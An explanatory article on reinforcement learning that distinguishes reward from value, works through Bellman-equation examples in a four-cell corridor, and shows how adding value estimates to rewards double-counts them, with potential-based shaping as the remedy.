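# Confusing reward with value in Bellman-style planning

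## Reward, value and how the Bellman recursion counts each future reward once

Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies how an agent (a program, a robot, sometimes a model of an animal) can learn to collect as much reward as possible over time. In the related field of planning, the agent already has a model of what its actions lead to and works out a course of action before it moves. Both fields assign two kinds of number to a situation. The reward is the number the agent receives for one step, and it expresses what the designer wants for its own sake. The value is a forecast of the total reward the agent will receive from this point on, with later rewards counting for less. Both are real numbers on the same scale, so a program can use one in place of the other without producing an error.

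The Bellman equation relates reward to value by splitting the value of a situation into the reward for the next step and the discounted value of whatever situation follows. It is named after Richard Bellman, the American mathematician who developed dynamic programming in the 1950s for problems in which each decision changes the options available for the next one. In 1957 he also introduced the Markov decision process, a version with discrete steps and random outcomes that is still the standard model in the field.

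That split counts every future reward once. The open textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists "confusing reward with value" first among its practical pitfalls, noting that a state with a low immediate reward can still have a high value if good outcomes follow it. Someone who forgets this misjudges the state. A designer who treats value as reward makes a more serious mistake, adding future rewards to a total that already contains them.

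### A corridor with one reward

An example is a corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4 from the left, with a goal to the right of cell 4. On each step, the agent moves one cell left, moves one cell right, or stays put. If it tries to move left from cell 1, it hits the wall and stays there. The step from cell 4 into the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode (one run from start to finish). Every other step gives a reward of 0.

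The state, s, is the agent's situation, and in the corridor it is simply the cell number. An action, a, is one of the three moves. A policy, π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always go right" is a policy, and so is "toss a fair coin between left and right". The reward, r, is the number that the agent receives for one transition from a state to the next. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards from some moment on:

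return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1. Let γ be 0.9. An agent that walks straight from cell 1 to the goal receives rewards of 0, 0, 0 and then 10, so its return is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29.

The value V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. The expectation averages over chance in both the policy and the world. The corridor's rewards are the same for every agent, but its values depend on the policy the agent follows. V* is the value under the best policy, which in this corridor is to go right every time.

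| Cell | Reward for a step right | V* (always go right) | V under the coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7.29 | 2.75 |
| 2 | 0 | 8.10 | 3.36 |
| 3 | 0 | 9.00 | 4.72 |
| 4 | 10 | 10.00 | 7.12 |

The designer of the corridor chose only the second column. The other two follow from it, given the layout, the discount factor and a policy. The agent observes each reward as it arrives but, as Bista points out, it has to compute or estimate the value, and the estimate can be wrong.

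In cell 4, the reward and the value are both 10 because the episode ends with the next step, so there are no later rewards to count. The two are also equal in every cell if γ is 0, since the agent then gives no weight to rewards after the next one. A one-step example is therefore a poor way to learn the difference between reward and value.

The action value, Q(s,a), is the expected return after the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the stated policy. If the agent follows the best policy afterwards, a step right from cell 3 has an action value of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, staying put has 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and a step left has 0 + 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. All three actions give a reward of 0, so the agent can't rank them by reward alone.

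The advantage, A(s,a), is Q(s,a) minus V(s), so it measures how much better the action is than the policy's average from that state. Under the best policy, no action has a positive advantage. In cell 3, a step right has advantage 0, staying has −0.9 and a step left has −1.71. Under the coin-toss policy, a step right from cell 3 has advantage 1.69 and a step left has −1.69. An action with a positive advantage under a poor policy can therefore have an advantage of zero under a good one. Weighted by the policy's probabilities, the advantages in a state always average to zero.

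### The Bellman equation, for a fixed policy and for the best one

The return has a simple property from which the rest follows. Take the factor γ out of everything after the first reward, and what stands in the brackets is again a return, the one that starts a step later:

return from now = r₁ + γ × (return from the next step)

Averaging both sides over the policy's choices and the world's chances gives the Bellman equation for a fixed policy π. Write p(s', r | s, a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to next state s' with reward r. Then

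V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σ p(s', r | s, a) × (r + γV(s'))

where the second sum runs over all next states and rewards. The short form is V(s) = E[r + γV(s')], with E for the average. For the coin toss in cell 3, half of 0.9 × 3.36 plus half of 0.9 × 7.12 gives 4.72, which agrees with the table.

The equation for the best policy replaces the average over actions by a maximum:

V*(s) = maxₐ Σ p(s', r | s, a) × (r + γV*(s'))

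In cell 3 this is 9, the largest of 9, 8.1 and 7.29. An agent that has V* needs to look only one step ahead, because V*(s') already includes the discounted rewards from all later steps. The action with the largest r + γV*(s') is therefore also the best action in the long run.

The recursion needs both terms. The goal has a value of 0 because no reward follows it. If a programmer drops r and has the agent choose the next state with the highest value, the agent in cell 4 compares moving to the goal (0), staying in cell 4 (10) and moving to cell 3 (9). It stays in cell 4 forever, one step from the only reward in the corridor.

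### Unrolling the recursion

Although V appears on both sides of the Bellman equation, substituting the equation into itself shows that it counts each future reward only once. Let s₀ be the present state, s₁, s₂ and so on the states that follow, and r₁, r₂ and so on the rewards along the way.

```
V(s₀) = E[ r₁ + γV(s₁) ]
      = E[ r₁ + γ( r₂ + γV(s₂) ) ]
      = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²V(s₂) ]
      = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³V(s₃) ]
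        …
      = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(sₙ) ]
```

The second line replaces V(s₁) with r₂ + γV(s₂). This is valid inside an average because V(s₁) is itself the average of r₂ + γV(s₂) over what can happen from s₁, and an average of averages, correctly weighted, is the overall average. The third line multiplies out. Each further line repeats these two steps.

The immediate reward r₁ is zero steps ahead, r₂ is one step ahead, and in general the reward m steps ahead is rₘ₊₁. In the last line, each reward up to rₙ has its own term, and the one m steps ahead has weight γᵐ. Every reward after rₙ appears only inside V(sₙ). A reward m steps from the start is m − n steps from sₙ, so it has weight γᵐ⁻ⁿ inside V(sₙ), and multiplying by the factor γⁿ in front gives γᵐ again. Each new line of the unrolling moves one reward out of V and into its own term, so every reward appears exactly once in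 each line.

The value term at the end also shrinks to zero as the recursion is expanded, leaving only the return, which is the discounted sum of the individual rewards. If no reward is larger than R in size, no value can be larger than R/(1 − γ) in size, because the weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ). With rewards of at most 10 and γ = 0.9, that limit is 100, so after fifty steps the leftover term is at most 0.9⁵⁰ × 100, or about 0.5.

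For the walk from cell 1 to the goal the accounts look like this.

| Steps unrolled | Reward in the open | Discounted value of the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7.29 | 7.29 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29 | 7.29 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.81 × 9 = 7.29 | 7.29 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.729 × 10 = 7.29 | 7.29 |
| 4 | 0.729 × 10 = 7.29 | 0 | 7.29 |

The 10 crosses from the third column to the second in the last row, and it leaves the third column as it does so.

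The substitution assumes that V(s₁) depends only on s₁, so the state must contain everything about the past that is relevant to the future. This is the Markov property, which gives the Markov decision process its name. In one of Bista's examples, a drone serves a wireless network, and its controller cannot make good decisions about charging if the state includes user demand but not the battery level. The value stored for a state then averages over situations with different futures, and the first line of the chain of equalities no longer holds. This flaw in the state description can produce bad forecasts without any double counting.

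A large value is not a sign of double counting either. Double counting means giving the same future reward more weight in a total than the return gives it, whereas a value can be large because the agent will receive a reward repeatedly. Suppose the goal in the corridor no longer ends the episode, and the step out of cell 4 gives a reward of 10 and puts the agent back in cell 1. Then V*(4) = 10 + 0.9 × V*(1) and V*(1) = 0.729 × V*(4), so V*(4) = 10/(1 − 0.6561), or about 29.1. This is almost three times the only reward in the corridor because the agent receives that reward on every lap, once every four steps. Each of these rewards is counted once, with weights of 1, 0.656, 0.430, and so on.

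### Why only one set of values fits

The unrolling started from a V that satisfies the Bellman equation. A short proof shows that exactly one V does when γ is below 1 and the number of states is finite, so "the value" is well defined.

Suppose two tables of values, U and W, both satisfy the Bellman equation for the best policy, and let d be the largest gap between them in any state. For any state and action, the two right-hand sides contain the same rewards with the same probabilities, so the rewards cancel in the difference. The remainder is γ times an average of the gaps at the next states, which is at most γd. Taking the maximum over actions does not widen the gap, because if two lists differ by at most some amount in every entry, their largest entries also differ by at most that amount. The gap in every state is therefore at most γd, and since d is the largest gap, d ≤ γd. Because γ is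 below 1, d must be 0, so U and W are identical. The argument for a fixed policy is the same without the maximum.

The same shrinking factor gives a way to compute the values. We start from any table of guesses and repeatedly apply the right-hand side to every state. Each sweep cuts the largest error to at most γ times what it was. From a table of zeros, the corridor needs four sweeps. The first sets cell 4 to 10, the second sets cell 3 to 9, the third sets cell 2 to 8.1, and the fourth sets cell 1 to 7.29. Starting from 100 in every cell, with the goal held at 0, takes 25 sweeps to reach the same values. Every cell's number falls by only a tenth per sweep, because it is computed from neighbours' inflated guesses that no reward supports.

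At γ = 1 this protection is gone. Write 12 in every cell of the original corridor. In cell 4 the agent can take 10 now, or stay and keep a forecast of 12, so the maximum is 12 and the equation holds; it holds in the other cells too. Yet no policy ever collects more than 10. Any number from 10 upwards passes the same test, because a forecast that nothing discounts can support itself in a circle. With γ = 0.9 the circle gives way, since an agent that stays put forever has V = 0.9 × V and hence a value of zero. (Tasks without discounting can still have well-defined values, for instance when every policy is bound to reach an end. The proof then needs that extra condition.)

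The rewards, transition probabilities, discount factor and policy together determine V, so a designer can make a state more valuable only by changing at least one of them.

### Returns that stop early and bootstrap

A learning agent rarely has the exact V, so it keeps estimates in a table or a neural network and adjusts them toward targets. One possible target is the full return, which the agent knows only when the episode is over. Another is the bootstrapped target r + γV(s'), which adds one observed reward to the discounted current estimate for the next state. That estimate replaces the part of the return the agent has not yet seen. Richard Sutton formalised learning from such targets in 1988 as temporal-difference learning. An exercise in Bista uses V(s) = 3, r = 1, V(s') = 5 and γ = 0.9. The target is 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, which is 2.5 above the estimate for s, so the agent raises the estimate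 part of the way to 5.5.

Between these two lies the n-step return, which uses n real rewards and then the estimate:

n-step return = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(sₙ)

This is the last line of the unrolling, without the average. With n = 1 it is the temporal-difference target, and with n as long as the episode it is the full return. Because it comes from the unrolling, it counts each future reward once for any n, using real rewards up to rₙ and the estimate for everything after.

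Any error in the estimate V enters the target with a weight of γⁿ. The expected n-step return therefore differs from the true value by at most γⁿ times the largest error in V. For γ = 0.9 and n = 10, this limit is about 35 per cent of that largest error.

Every n gives an acceptable target, so any weighted average of these targets is also acceptable. The most common one is the λ-return, which gives the n-step return a weight of (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. The weights sum to one because the series 1 + λ + λ² + … adds up to 1/(1 − λ). If the episode ends after T steps, every n-step return with n ≥ T equals the full return, so the full return gets all the remaining weight, λᵀ⁻¹.

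In this average, the reward m steps ahead appears explicitly in every n-step return with n larger than m. Those returns have a combined weight of λᵐ, so the explicit reward has weight λᵐγᵐ. The shorter returns have a combined weight of 1 − λᵐ and include the reward only through a value estimate, where it also has weight γᵐ if the estimates are correct. The two parts add up to γᵐ, the same weight as in the plain return. With λ = 0.5 and a start in cell 1, the corridor's reward of 10 is three steps ahead, so one eighth of its weight comes from the actual reward and seven eighths from value estimates. Its total contribution is 7.29.

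There is a compact way to write the same thing:

λ-return from now = r₁ + γ × ((1 − λ)V(s₁) + λ × (λ-return from the next step))

The outer bracket contains two estimates of the same quantity, the return after the first reward, weighted by 1 − λ and λ. Adding them without the weights would count that return twice. In the corridor, which has a single reward of 10, the one-step return and the full return from cell 1 are both 7.29 when the estimates are correct. Their average is also 7.29, but their sum is 14.58.

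More experience can correct an error in the value estimates, but it can't correct weights that sum to two. Suppose the agent estimates the value of cell 2 as 10 when its true value is 8.1, and λ is still 0.5. The one-step return from cell 1 becomes 9, the longer returns stay at 7.29, and the λ-return is about 8.15. This target is too high, but more experience of cell 2 will correct the estimate and therefore the target.

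### Rewards paid in a state and rewards paid on the way into it

Textbooks and program libraries differ on when a reward arrives, and the difference decides what V(s) includes. In the corridor the agent receives its reward for a transition. Bista writes the model in this form too, with next state and reward arriving together after each action. The value of a state then covers only what comes after it:

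V(s) = E[r + γV(s')]

Whatever the agent received on entering s is already behind it. The goal has value 0.

In the other convention each state has a reward R(s), which the agent receives for being there. Write U for the value under this convention. It includes the present state's own reward:

U(s) = R(s) + γE[U(s')]

Let the goal have R = 10 and every cell R = 0. The two conventions then give these values under the best policy.

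| Convention | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward on the transition, V | 7.29 | 8.10 | 9.00 | 10.00 | 0 |
| Reward in the state, U | 6.56 | 7.29 | 8.10 | 9.00 | 10.00 |

When the transition reward is the reward of the state that the agent enters, U(s) = R(s) + γV(s). In cell 4, U is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and at the goal it is 10 + 0 = 10. The best policy is the same in both conventions, because r + γV(s') in the transition convention equals U(s') in the other. Some authors use a third form, r(s,a), which is the average reward for an action over its possible next states. With this form, V(s) contains the same rewards as in the transition convention.

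Neither convention is more correct, but a program has to use one consistently. Suppose one part of a program computes U, and another part, written for transition rewards, adds the 10 for entering the goal to the discounted value of the goal. For cell 4 it gets 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19, which counts the goal's reward twice. The correct value is 10 under the transition convention and 9 under the state convention. A programmer can catch this error by checking the value the program gives to a terminal state, which must be 0 under the transition convention and the state's own reward under the state convention. This value shows which term already includes the final reward.

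A smaller difference is that some authors give the reward for the action at time t the index t, while others use t + 1. This doesn't change the sums as long as the first reward after the present state has weight 1.

### The same distinction without time steps

The difference between reward and value does not depend on discounting or sequences of states. Eliezer Yudkowsky drew it for ordinary choices in his essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007). He calls something a terminal value if a person wants it without regard to further consequences, and an instrumental value if the person wants it strictly because of what it leads to. English uses "want" for both, so he sets up a small decision system in which the two belong to separate types, like integers and floating-point numbers in a programming language that never converts one into the other.

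The system has four elements: a list of outcomes (the sister lives, the sister dies), a list of actions (give her penicillin, do not), a utility function and a conditional probability function. The utility function assigns 1 if she lives and 0 if she dies. The conditional probability function gives the chance of each outcome after each action. She lives with probability 0.9 if given penicillin and 0.3 if not. The expected utility of an action is the sum over outcomes of utility times probability, which is 0.9 for giving penicillin and 0.3 for not giving it. The system picks the action with the higher expected utility, which is giving penicillin.

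Utility is thus a property of outcomes, while expected utility is a property of actions. Both are real numbers, but Yudkowsky points out that wind speed and temperature are too, and they are still different quantities. He gives the example of a philosopher who holds that people care only about their own states of mind. When asked about a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck, the philosopher replies that she did it for the feeling of importance she attached to the decision. Yudkowsky suggests answering, "TYPE ERROR: No constructor found for Expected_Utility → Utility." The philosopher started with a claim about which outcomes the mother wants, but then treated the expected utility of her action as one of those outcomes.

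In the corridor example, expected utility corresponds to the action value Q, and utility corresponds to the return of a complete history. The corridor fits the four elements completely if each action is a whole plan and each outcome is a whole path. But ten steps with three moves each make 59,049 plans, while the Bellman recursion needs only four stored numbers. Yudkowsky also notes that the flat system computes decisions inefficiently, and that it contains no instrumental values because actions lead straight to outcomes. Instrumental values return once the system represents the chain of causes. If state B regularly leads to C, a planner can first look for a B that leads to C and then for an action that leads to B. In his account, the instrumental value of B is purely a cached result that aids computation.

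The parallel has a limit. In the flat system, a utility and an expected utility never belong in the same sum, so a strict type-checker could reject any such addition. The Bellman equation correctly adds r and γV(s'), because V(s') stands for the rewards after r, which appear nowhere else in the sum. A type-checker that only distinguished rewards from values would catch a value in the reward's slot, but it would miss a sum in which a legitimate reward term and a legitimate value term cover the same period, such as the 19 in cell 4.

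Yudkowsky gives a practical test for telling the two kinds of number apart. Instrumental value depends on beliefs about what leads to what, so it should change as soon as those beliefs do. In his example, a planner pockets the car keys to drive to a supermarket for chocolate, then takes them back out when the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the chocolate there. The same test works in the corridor. If a wall is added between cells 3 and 4 and every reward stays the same, the step from cell 4 into the goal still gives a reward of 10 and V*(4) is still 10, but V* in cells 1, 2 and 3 drops to zero.

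## What the algebra shows when a value estimate is added to the reward

Suppose the designer of the corridor works out V* correctly and then, hoping to guide the agent, pays it out. On every transition into a state s' the agent now receives

r + γV(s')

instead of r, and it sums these payments with discount factor γ as it would any other reward. V is a fixed table and its entries are right. (An estimate that the agent is still learning from these payments brings further trouble.) The expression itself is the one that a Bellman planner maximises at each step. The mistake is to collect it at every step and add up the results.

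The corridor contains a single reward of 10, but on the walk from cell 1 to the goal the agent receives 7.29, 8.10, 9.00 and 10.00. Each of these is worth 7.29 when discounted to the start, so the total is 29.16, four times the true return.

### Why a reward m steps ahead is counted m + 1 times

Hold the policy fixed and let V be its value. By the Bellman equation, r + γV(s') averages to V(s), so on average the agent receives V(s₀) for its first step, V(s₁) for its second, and so on. Call the inflated total W:

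W(s₀) = E[V(s₀) + γV(s₁) + γ²V(s₂) + …]

Now follow the reward that lies m steps ahead. As in the unrolling, the term γᵏV(sₖ) contains it with weight γᵏ × γᵐ⁻ᵏ = γᵐ. This holds for k = 0, 1, …, m, and then it stops, since the agent has by then collected the reward and no later value includes it. That makes m + 1 copies, and the weight of the reward in the total is

(m + 1)γᵐ

*Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* (Tang, Rowland and colleagues, 2021) defines the same kind of quantity, a value function that treats V as the reward, while studying how values under one discount factor relate to values under another. If the matrix P holds the transition probabilities under the policy, then V = (I − γP)⁻¹r, and applying the same inverse again gives W = (I − γP)⁻²r. The paper expands powers of this inverse by counting. A reward m steps away is counted once for each way of splitting those steps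 into the steps before V is given as reward and the steps still to go at that point, which makes m + 1 times in total. If the designer then gave W as a reward as well, the delay would split into three parts and the count would be (m + 1)(m + 2)/2. The corridor's reward would then count ten times from cell 1.

For γ = 0.9 the weights are these.

| Steps ahead, m | Correct weight γᵐ | Weight with V paid as reward |
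|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 2.92 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 3.87 |
| 9 | 0.39 | 3.87 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 2.55 |
| 33 | 0.03 | 1.05 |
| 34 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

An immediate reward keeps its weight of 1 because no earlier value estimate on the path included it. Every later reward gains weight, and a reward eight or nine steps away weighs about 3.9 times as much as the same reward now. Discounting makes a delayed reward weigh less than an immediate one only when it is 34 or more steps away.

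Delaying a reward from m to m + 1 steps away multiplies its weight by γ(m + 2)/(m + 1). For an immediate reward this factor is 2γ, so when γ is below one half, the weights fall with delay and the planner still prefers earlier rewards, though less strongly than it should. The distortion grows quickly as γ approaches 1. At 0.99, which Tang and colleagues give as the most common setting in many simulated robot-control tasks, the weight peaks at 98 and 99 steps, where a reward counts about 37 times as much as the same reward received immediately.

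### Letting the planner choose

With a fixed policy, the error only makes the forecast wrong, but it does harm once a planner uses the forecast to choose actions. For example, an agent in cell 4 can leave, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, or stay, which gives 0, so V*(4) = 10. When the discounted value estimate is added to the reward, leaving still earns 10 because the goal has value 0, but staying now earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and returns the agent to the same choice.

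If the agent stays once and then leaves, it gets 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18. If it stays for ever, it gets 9 at every step, for a total of 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90. The true return of staying for ever is 0, so a planner that maximises the inflated total picks the worst plan available in the cell, even with an accurate value table.

That 90 combines two distortions. We can separate them by comparing the effect of adding V*, which assumes that the agent will act well from the next step on, with the effect of adding the value of what the agent will actually do.

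| Plan in cell 4 | True return | Total with V* paid | Total with the plan's own value paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave now | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Stay once, then leave | 9.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Stay twice, then leave | 8.1 | 25.2 | 24.3 |
| Stay 8 times, then leave | 4.3 | 55.6 | 38.7 |
| Stay 20 times, then leave | 1.2 | 80.3 | 25.5 |
| Stay for ever | 0 | 90.0 | 0 |

The last column is 10 × (m + 1)γᵐ, the formula from the fixed policy. The planner delays the reward for eight or nine steps because each step of waiting adds another copy of it. After that, discounting outweighs the gain from waiting longer. The agent does eventually leave, because a plan that never leaves has a value of 0, and adding that value to the reward changes nothing.

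The middle column keeps rising because V* credits cell 4 with the 10 that a good agent would collect next, and the agent receives that credit whether or not it ever collects the reward. The planner therefore prefers loitering. "Double counting" is almost too mild a name for this error, since the planner's total is 90 when the agent has collected zero.

### What each distortion needs from the environment

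Adding values to rewards can make a planner prefer a later reward to an earlier one, even if it never revisits a state. For example, suppose a fork leads to two one-way roads, where one gives a reward of 10 on the next step and the other gives 6 three steps later. The correct returns are 10 and 4.37. When values are added to the rewards, the returns become 10 and 17.50, so the planner chooses the longer road with the smaller reward.

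The agent can loiter only if it can keep returning to a state, or a loop of states, whose value in the table stays high. Whether loitering scores higher also depends on how soon the agent can get the real reward again. If leaving cell 4 yields 10 and puts the agent straight back in cell 4, V*(4) is 100. Leaving then yields 10 + 90 at every step and staying yields 90, so the planner collects the reward as it should. If the agent instead has to walk round from cell 1, with a lap of four steps, the totals are about 251 for walking laps and 262 for standing still in cell 4, so loitering scores only about 4 per cent higher. When leaving ends the episode, loitering scores nine times as much as leaving.

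*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a similar pair of conditions for severe damage in agents that maximise average reward per step over an endless run. The first is that some states offer high reward but the agent cannot visit them often. The second is that other states have high value and the agent can visit them often, but they yield reward well below average.

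The paper's example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with reward 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. Success takes it to an instrumental state with reward −1, from which it can move to a terminal goal with a large reward M and then back to the common state. ("Terminal" is used in Yudkowsky's sense, meaning wanted for its own sake.) If ε is 0.01 and M is 100, an agent that always tries to move to the next state averages about 0.97 per step. If the instrumental state's reward is changed from −1 to M/20, which is 5, the same policy averages about 1.03 in the new reward, while staying in the instrumental state averages 5. An agent that maximizes the new reward therefore stays there and earns −1 per step in the original reward, the lowest average any policy can get.

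Marklund and colleagues see this pattern in a trained agent from a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, in which programs played Atari games using reward functions learned from human judgements. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to cross a ladder to fetch a key, but it stayed at the top rung indefinitely. This fits the two conditions well, because the top rung is easy to reach again and again, whereas finishing the level ends the game. It is still an interpretation of one game, and Marklund and colleagues prove their theorem only for the three-state example, leaving a general version to future work.

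### How much value it takes

A designer might add only a fraction of the value, paying r + βγV(s') with β between 0 and 1. A reward m steps ahead then has weight (1 + βm)γᵐ. Waiting one step for it pays off when (1 + β)γ is greater than 1. Staying for ever in cell 4 earns 10 × βγ/(1 − γ), which beats 10 when βγ is greater than 1 − γ. These are the same condition:

β > (1 − γ)/γ

The threshold is 1/9 for γ = 0.9 and 1/99 for γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.99, adding just over 1 per cent of the value to the reward is therefore enough to produce an agent that never leaves.

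Below the threshold, adding a value estimate to the reward can be justified as a way to approximate a larger discount factor, as Tang and colleagues show. They want the value under a discount factor γ' that is larger than γ, but training directly with a large discount factor often goes badly. Their identity starts from V(s₀) under γ and adds the later values V(s₁), V(s₂) and so on, each multiplied by γ' − γ and discounted at γ'. A reward m steps ahead then has a total weight of exactly γ'ᵐ. Discounting the later values at γ instead gives a first approximation, which is equivalent to adding a bonus of (γ' − γ)V(s') to the reward. So a small β makes the planner behave roughly as if its discount factor were (1 + β)γ. It gives more weight to later rewards, which may even be what the designer wanted. In their robot-control experiments, mixing this approximation into a standard learning algorithm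 generally improved the results, and a weight of 0.01 on it worked best.

The threshold is (1 + β)γ = 1. Adding all of γV(s') to the reward at γ = 0.9 is equivalent to using a discount factor of 1.8. No sensible planning problem has that discount factor, because a reward would nearly double in importance with every step of delay.

However, no fraction above zero is safe in every environment. Marklund and colleagues define the degree of conflation as the weight β in a blend (1 − β)r + βV*, ignoring scaling and constant shifts. They prove that for any fixed degree above zero, a large enough M and a small enough ε make the agent go to the instrumental state and stay there.

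### Scores for progress

Designers seldom add V* itself to the reward. More often they add a progress score, which serves as a rough value estimate, and the same algebra applies. In *ViStep-RL*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) train agents on visual tasks made up of subgoals and compare two ways of turning a progress score Φ between 0 and 1 into reward. A cumulative reward gives the agent Φ after every action, so a subgoal with a share w of the score, achieved at action t in an episode of T actions, adds w(T − t + 1) to the total reward. If the reward is instead the change in Φ, the same subgoal adds w once.

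With five equal subgoals and 20 actions, a subgoal achieved at the fifth action earns 3.2 under the cumulative scheme and 0.2 under the other scheme. If completing the last subgoal ended the episode, an agent with four of the five done would earn 0.8 for each action it waited and a single reward of 1 for finishing, so it would do better to wait whenever it had two or more actions left.

Paying for changes doesn't settle everything once the agent discounts. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), a work on reward models for robotic manipulation, examines the reward Φ(s') − Φ(s) under γ < 1. Collecting the terms for each state in a run of T steps gives

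Σ γᵗ(Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)) = γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ⁻¹Φ(sₜ)

where the last sum runs over the states in between. That sum is an accumulated state value, and *Robo-Dopamine* concludes that the agent has an incentive to reach a high-progress state and stagnate there, collecting reward at each step.

The conclusion is stronger than the formula allows. An agent that stands still receives Φ(s) − Φ(s) = 0, while a step from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.1. The formula favors standing still in a narrower case, when the agent has to give up some progress before it can finish. Suppose it must drop from 0.9 to 0.5 now and can jump to 1 three steps later. With γ = 0.9, the discounted change is −0.4 + 0.729 × 0.5, or about −0.04, so the agent stays at 0.9. Without discounting, the same detour adds 0.1. Potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward, removes the accumulated sum.

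### When the choice survives

An inflated total can still rank the options correctly, most simply when every option gets the same bonus. If all the next states have the same value, γV(s') adds the same constant to each option and the ranking doesn't change. Adding a constant at every step also preserves the ranking, provided that all plans last equally long or none of them ends. Marklund and colleagues use agents that run forever, so they can treat two reward functions that differ only by a constant as expressing the same preferences.

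It fails where the agent can affect how long the episode lasts. Adding 2 to every reward in cell 4 makes leaving now worth 12, but staying for ever worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) also warn that repeated bonuses in tasks that terminate can favour longer runs or a delayed ending. They add that giving a bonus only once prevents the accumulation but can still change which path the agent prefers. They studied reward code that language models wrote for small grid worlds, and an audit of it found "reward flooding" to be one of two recurring faults. One of their automatic checks flags agents that show its symptom, a high average reward with a low success rate.

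Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the ranking unchanged, because it multiplies every return by that number. Counting values as reward has this effect when all the rewards being compared are equally far ahead, since each is then multiplied by the same factor, m + 1. For example, two one-way corridors of four steps, with prizes of 10 and 6, have correct returns of 7.29 and 4.37 and inflated returns of 29.16 and 17.50. The planner picks the better corridor either way. In the fork example, the ranking reversed because the roads had different lengths, so their rewards were multiplied by different factors.

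The extra copy is sometimes too small to matter. *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (2021) describes a method that learns how much each state contributes to later reward and adds that prediction to the environment's reward. The paper acknowledges that this can "double count" a reward, since ordinary value learning credits the same state again, but it reports no problem in practice and attributes this to a low discount factor combined with long delays. The arithmetic supports this explanation, but only for tasks with long delays. At γ = 0.9, the second credit is about half a per cent of a reward 50 steps away, but 81 per cent of a reward two steps away. The paper leaves tests of variants without the double count to later work.

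The last planner takes the action with the largest r + γV*(s') but does not sum these numbers over steps, so in cell 4 it chooses to leave. This is the one-step lookahead of the Bellman equation, which *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes as acting greedily on the optimal value function. If the table holds the values of a weaker policy, the greedy choice improves on that policy but may not be the best.

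An agent that receives r + γV*(s') as its reward makes exactly this choice if it gives no weight to later rewards, but even a small weight can change the choice. If the agent discounts later rewards by its own factor δ, while V* was computed with γ = 0.9, then staying once in cell 4 and then leaving is worth 9 + 10δ. This is more than the 10 it gets for leaving immediately whenever δ is above 0.1.

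## Theorems on how value estimates can enter the reward without double counting

An agent that receives r + γV*(s') collects a payment each time it enters a valuable state and gives nothing up when it leaves one. Potential-based shaping adds the missing charge. The agent receives

r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

where the potential Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. The word "shaping" comes from animal training, in which a trainer rewards small steps towards the behaviour that is wanted in the end. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) that adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) never changes which policies are best. They also proved that no other kind of bonus has this property in every environment.

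Two agents that had learned the wrong thing motivated their work. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for progress towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles near the start, collecting the reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal. David Andre and Astro Teller rewarded a soccer-playing robot for touching the ball, since possession matters in soccer. The robot learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible.

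### The proof by telescoping

Take any path s₀, s₁, s₂, … and add up only the shaping terms, each discounted to the start. The first three steps give

```
    γΦ(s₁)  −   Φ(s₀)
 + γ²Φ(s₂)  −  γΦ(s₁)
 + γ³Φ(s₃)  − γ²Φ(s₂)
 = γ³Φ(s₃)  −   Φ(s₀)
```

Each intermediate potential is added on arriving at a state and subtracted with the same weight on leaving it, so it cancels. After T steps the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the task never ends, the first term shrinks to zero, provided γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, and only −Φ(s₀) remains.

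The policy has no influence on the starting state, so the returns of all policies from that state change by the same amount. If V' and Q' are the values under the shaped reward, then for any policy

V'(s) = V(s) − Φ(s) and Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

All the action values in a state shift by the same amount, so their ranking and the advantages don't change. This holds for poor policies as well as the best one. A policy whose return is 3 below the best before shaping is still 3 below it afterwards.

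An agent can earn shaping reward by going round in a circle, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. A lap of n steps that starts and ends in s adds −(1 − γⁿ)Φ(s), which is positive if Φ(s) is negative. With a potential of −20 in every state and γ = 0.9, the agent receives 2 on every step, whatever it does. The theorem implies only that no policy can get a larger shaping total than another by looping. In this example, if the task never ends, every policy collects the same discounted total of 20.

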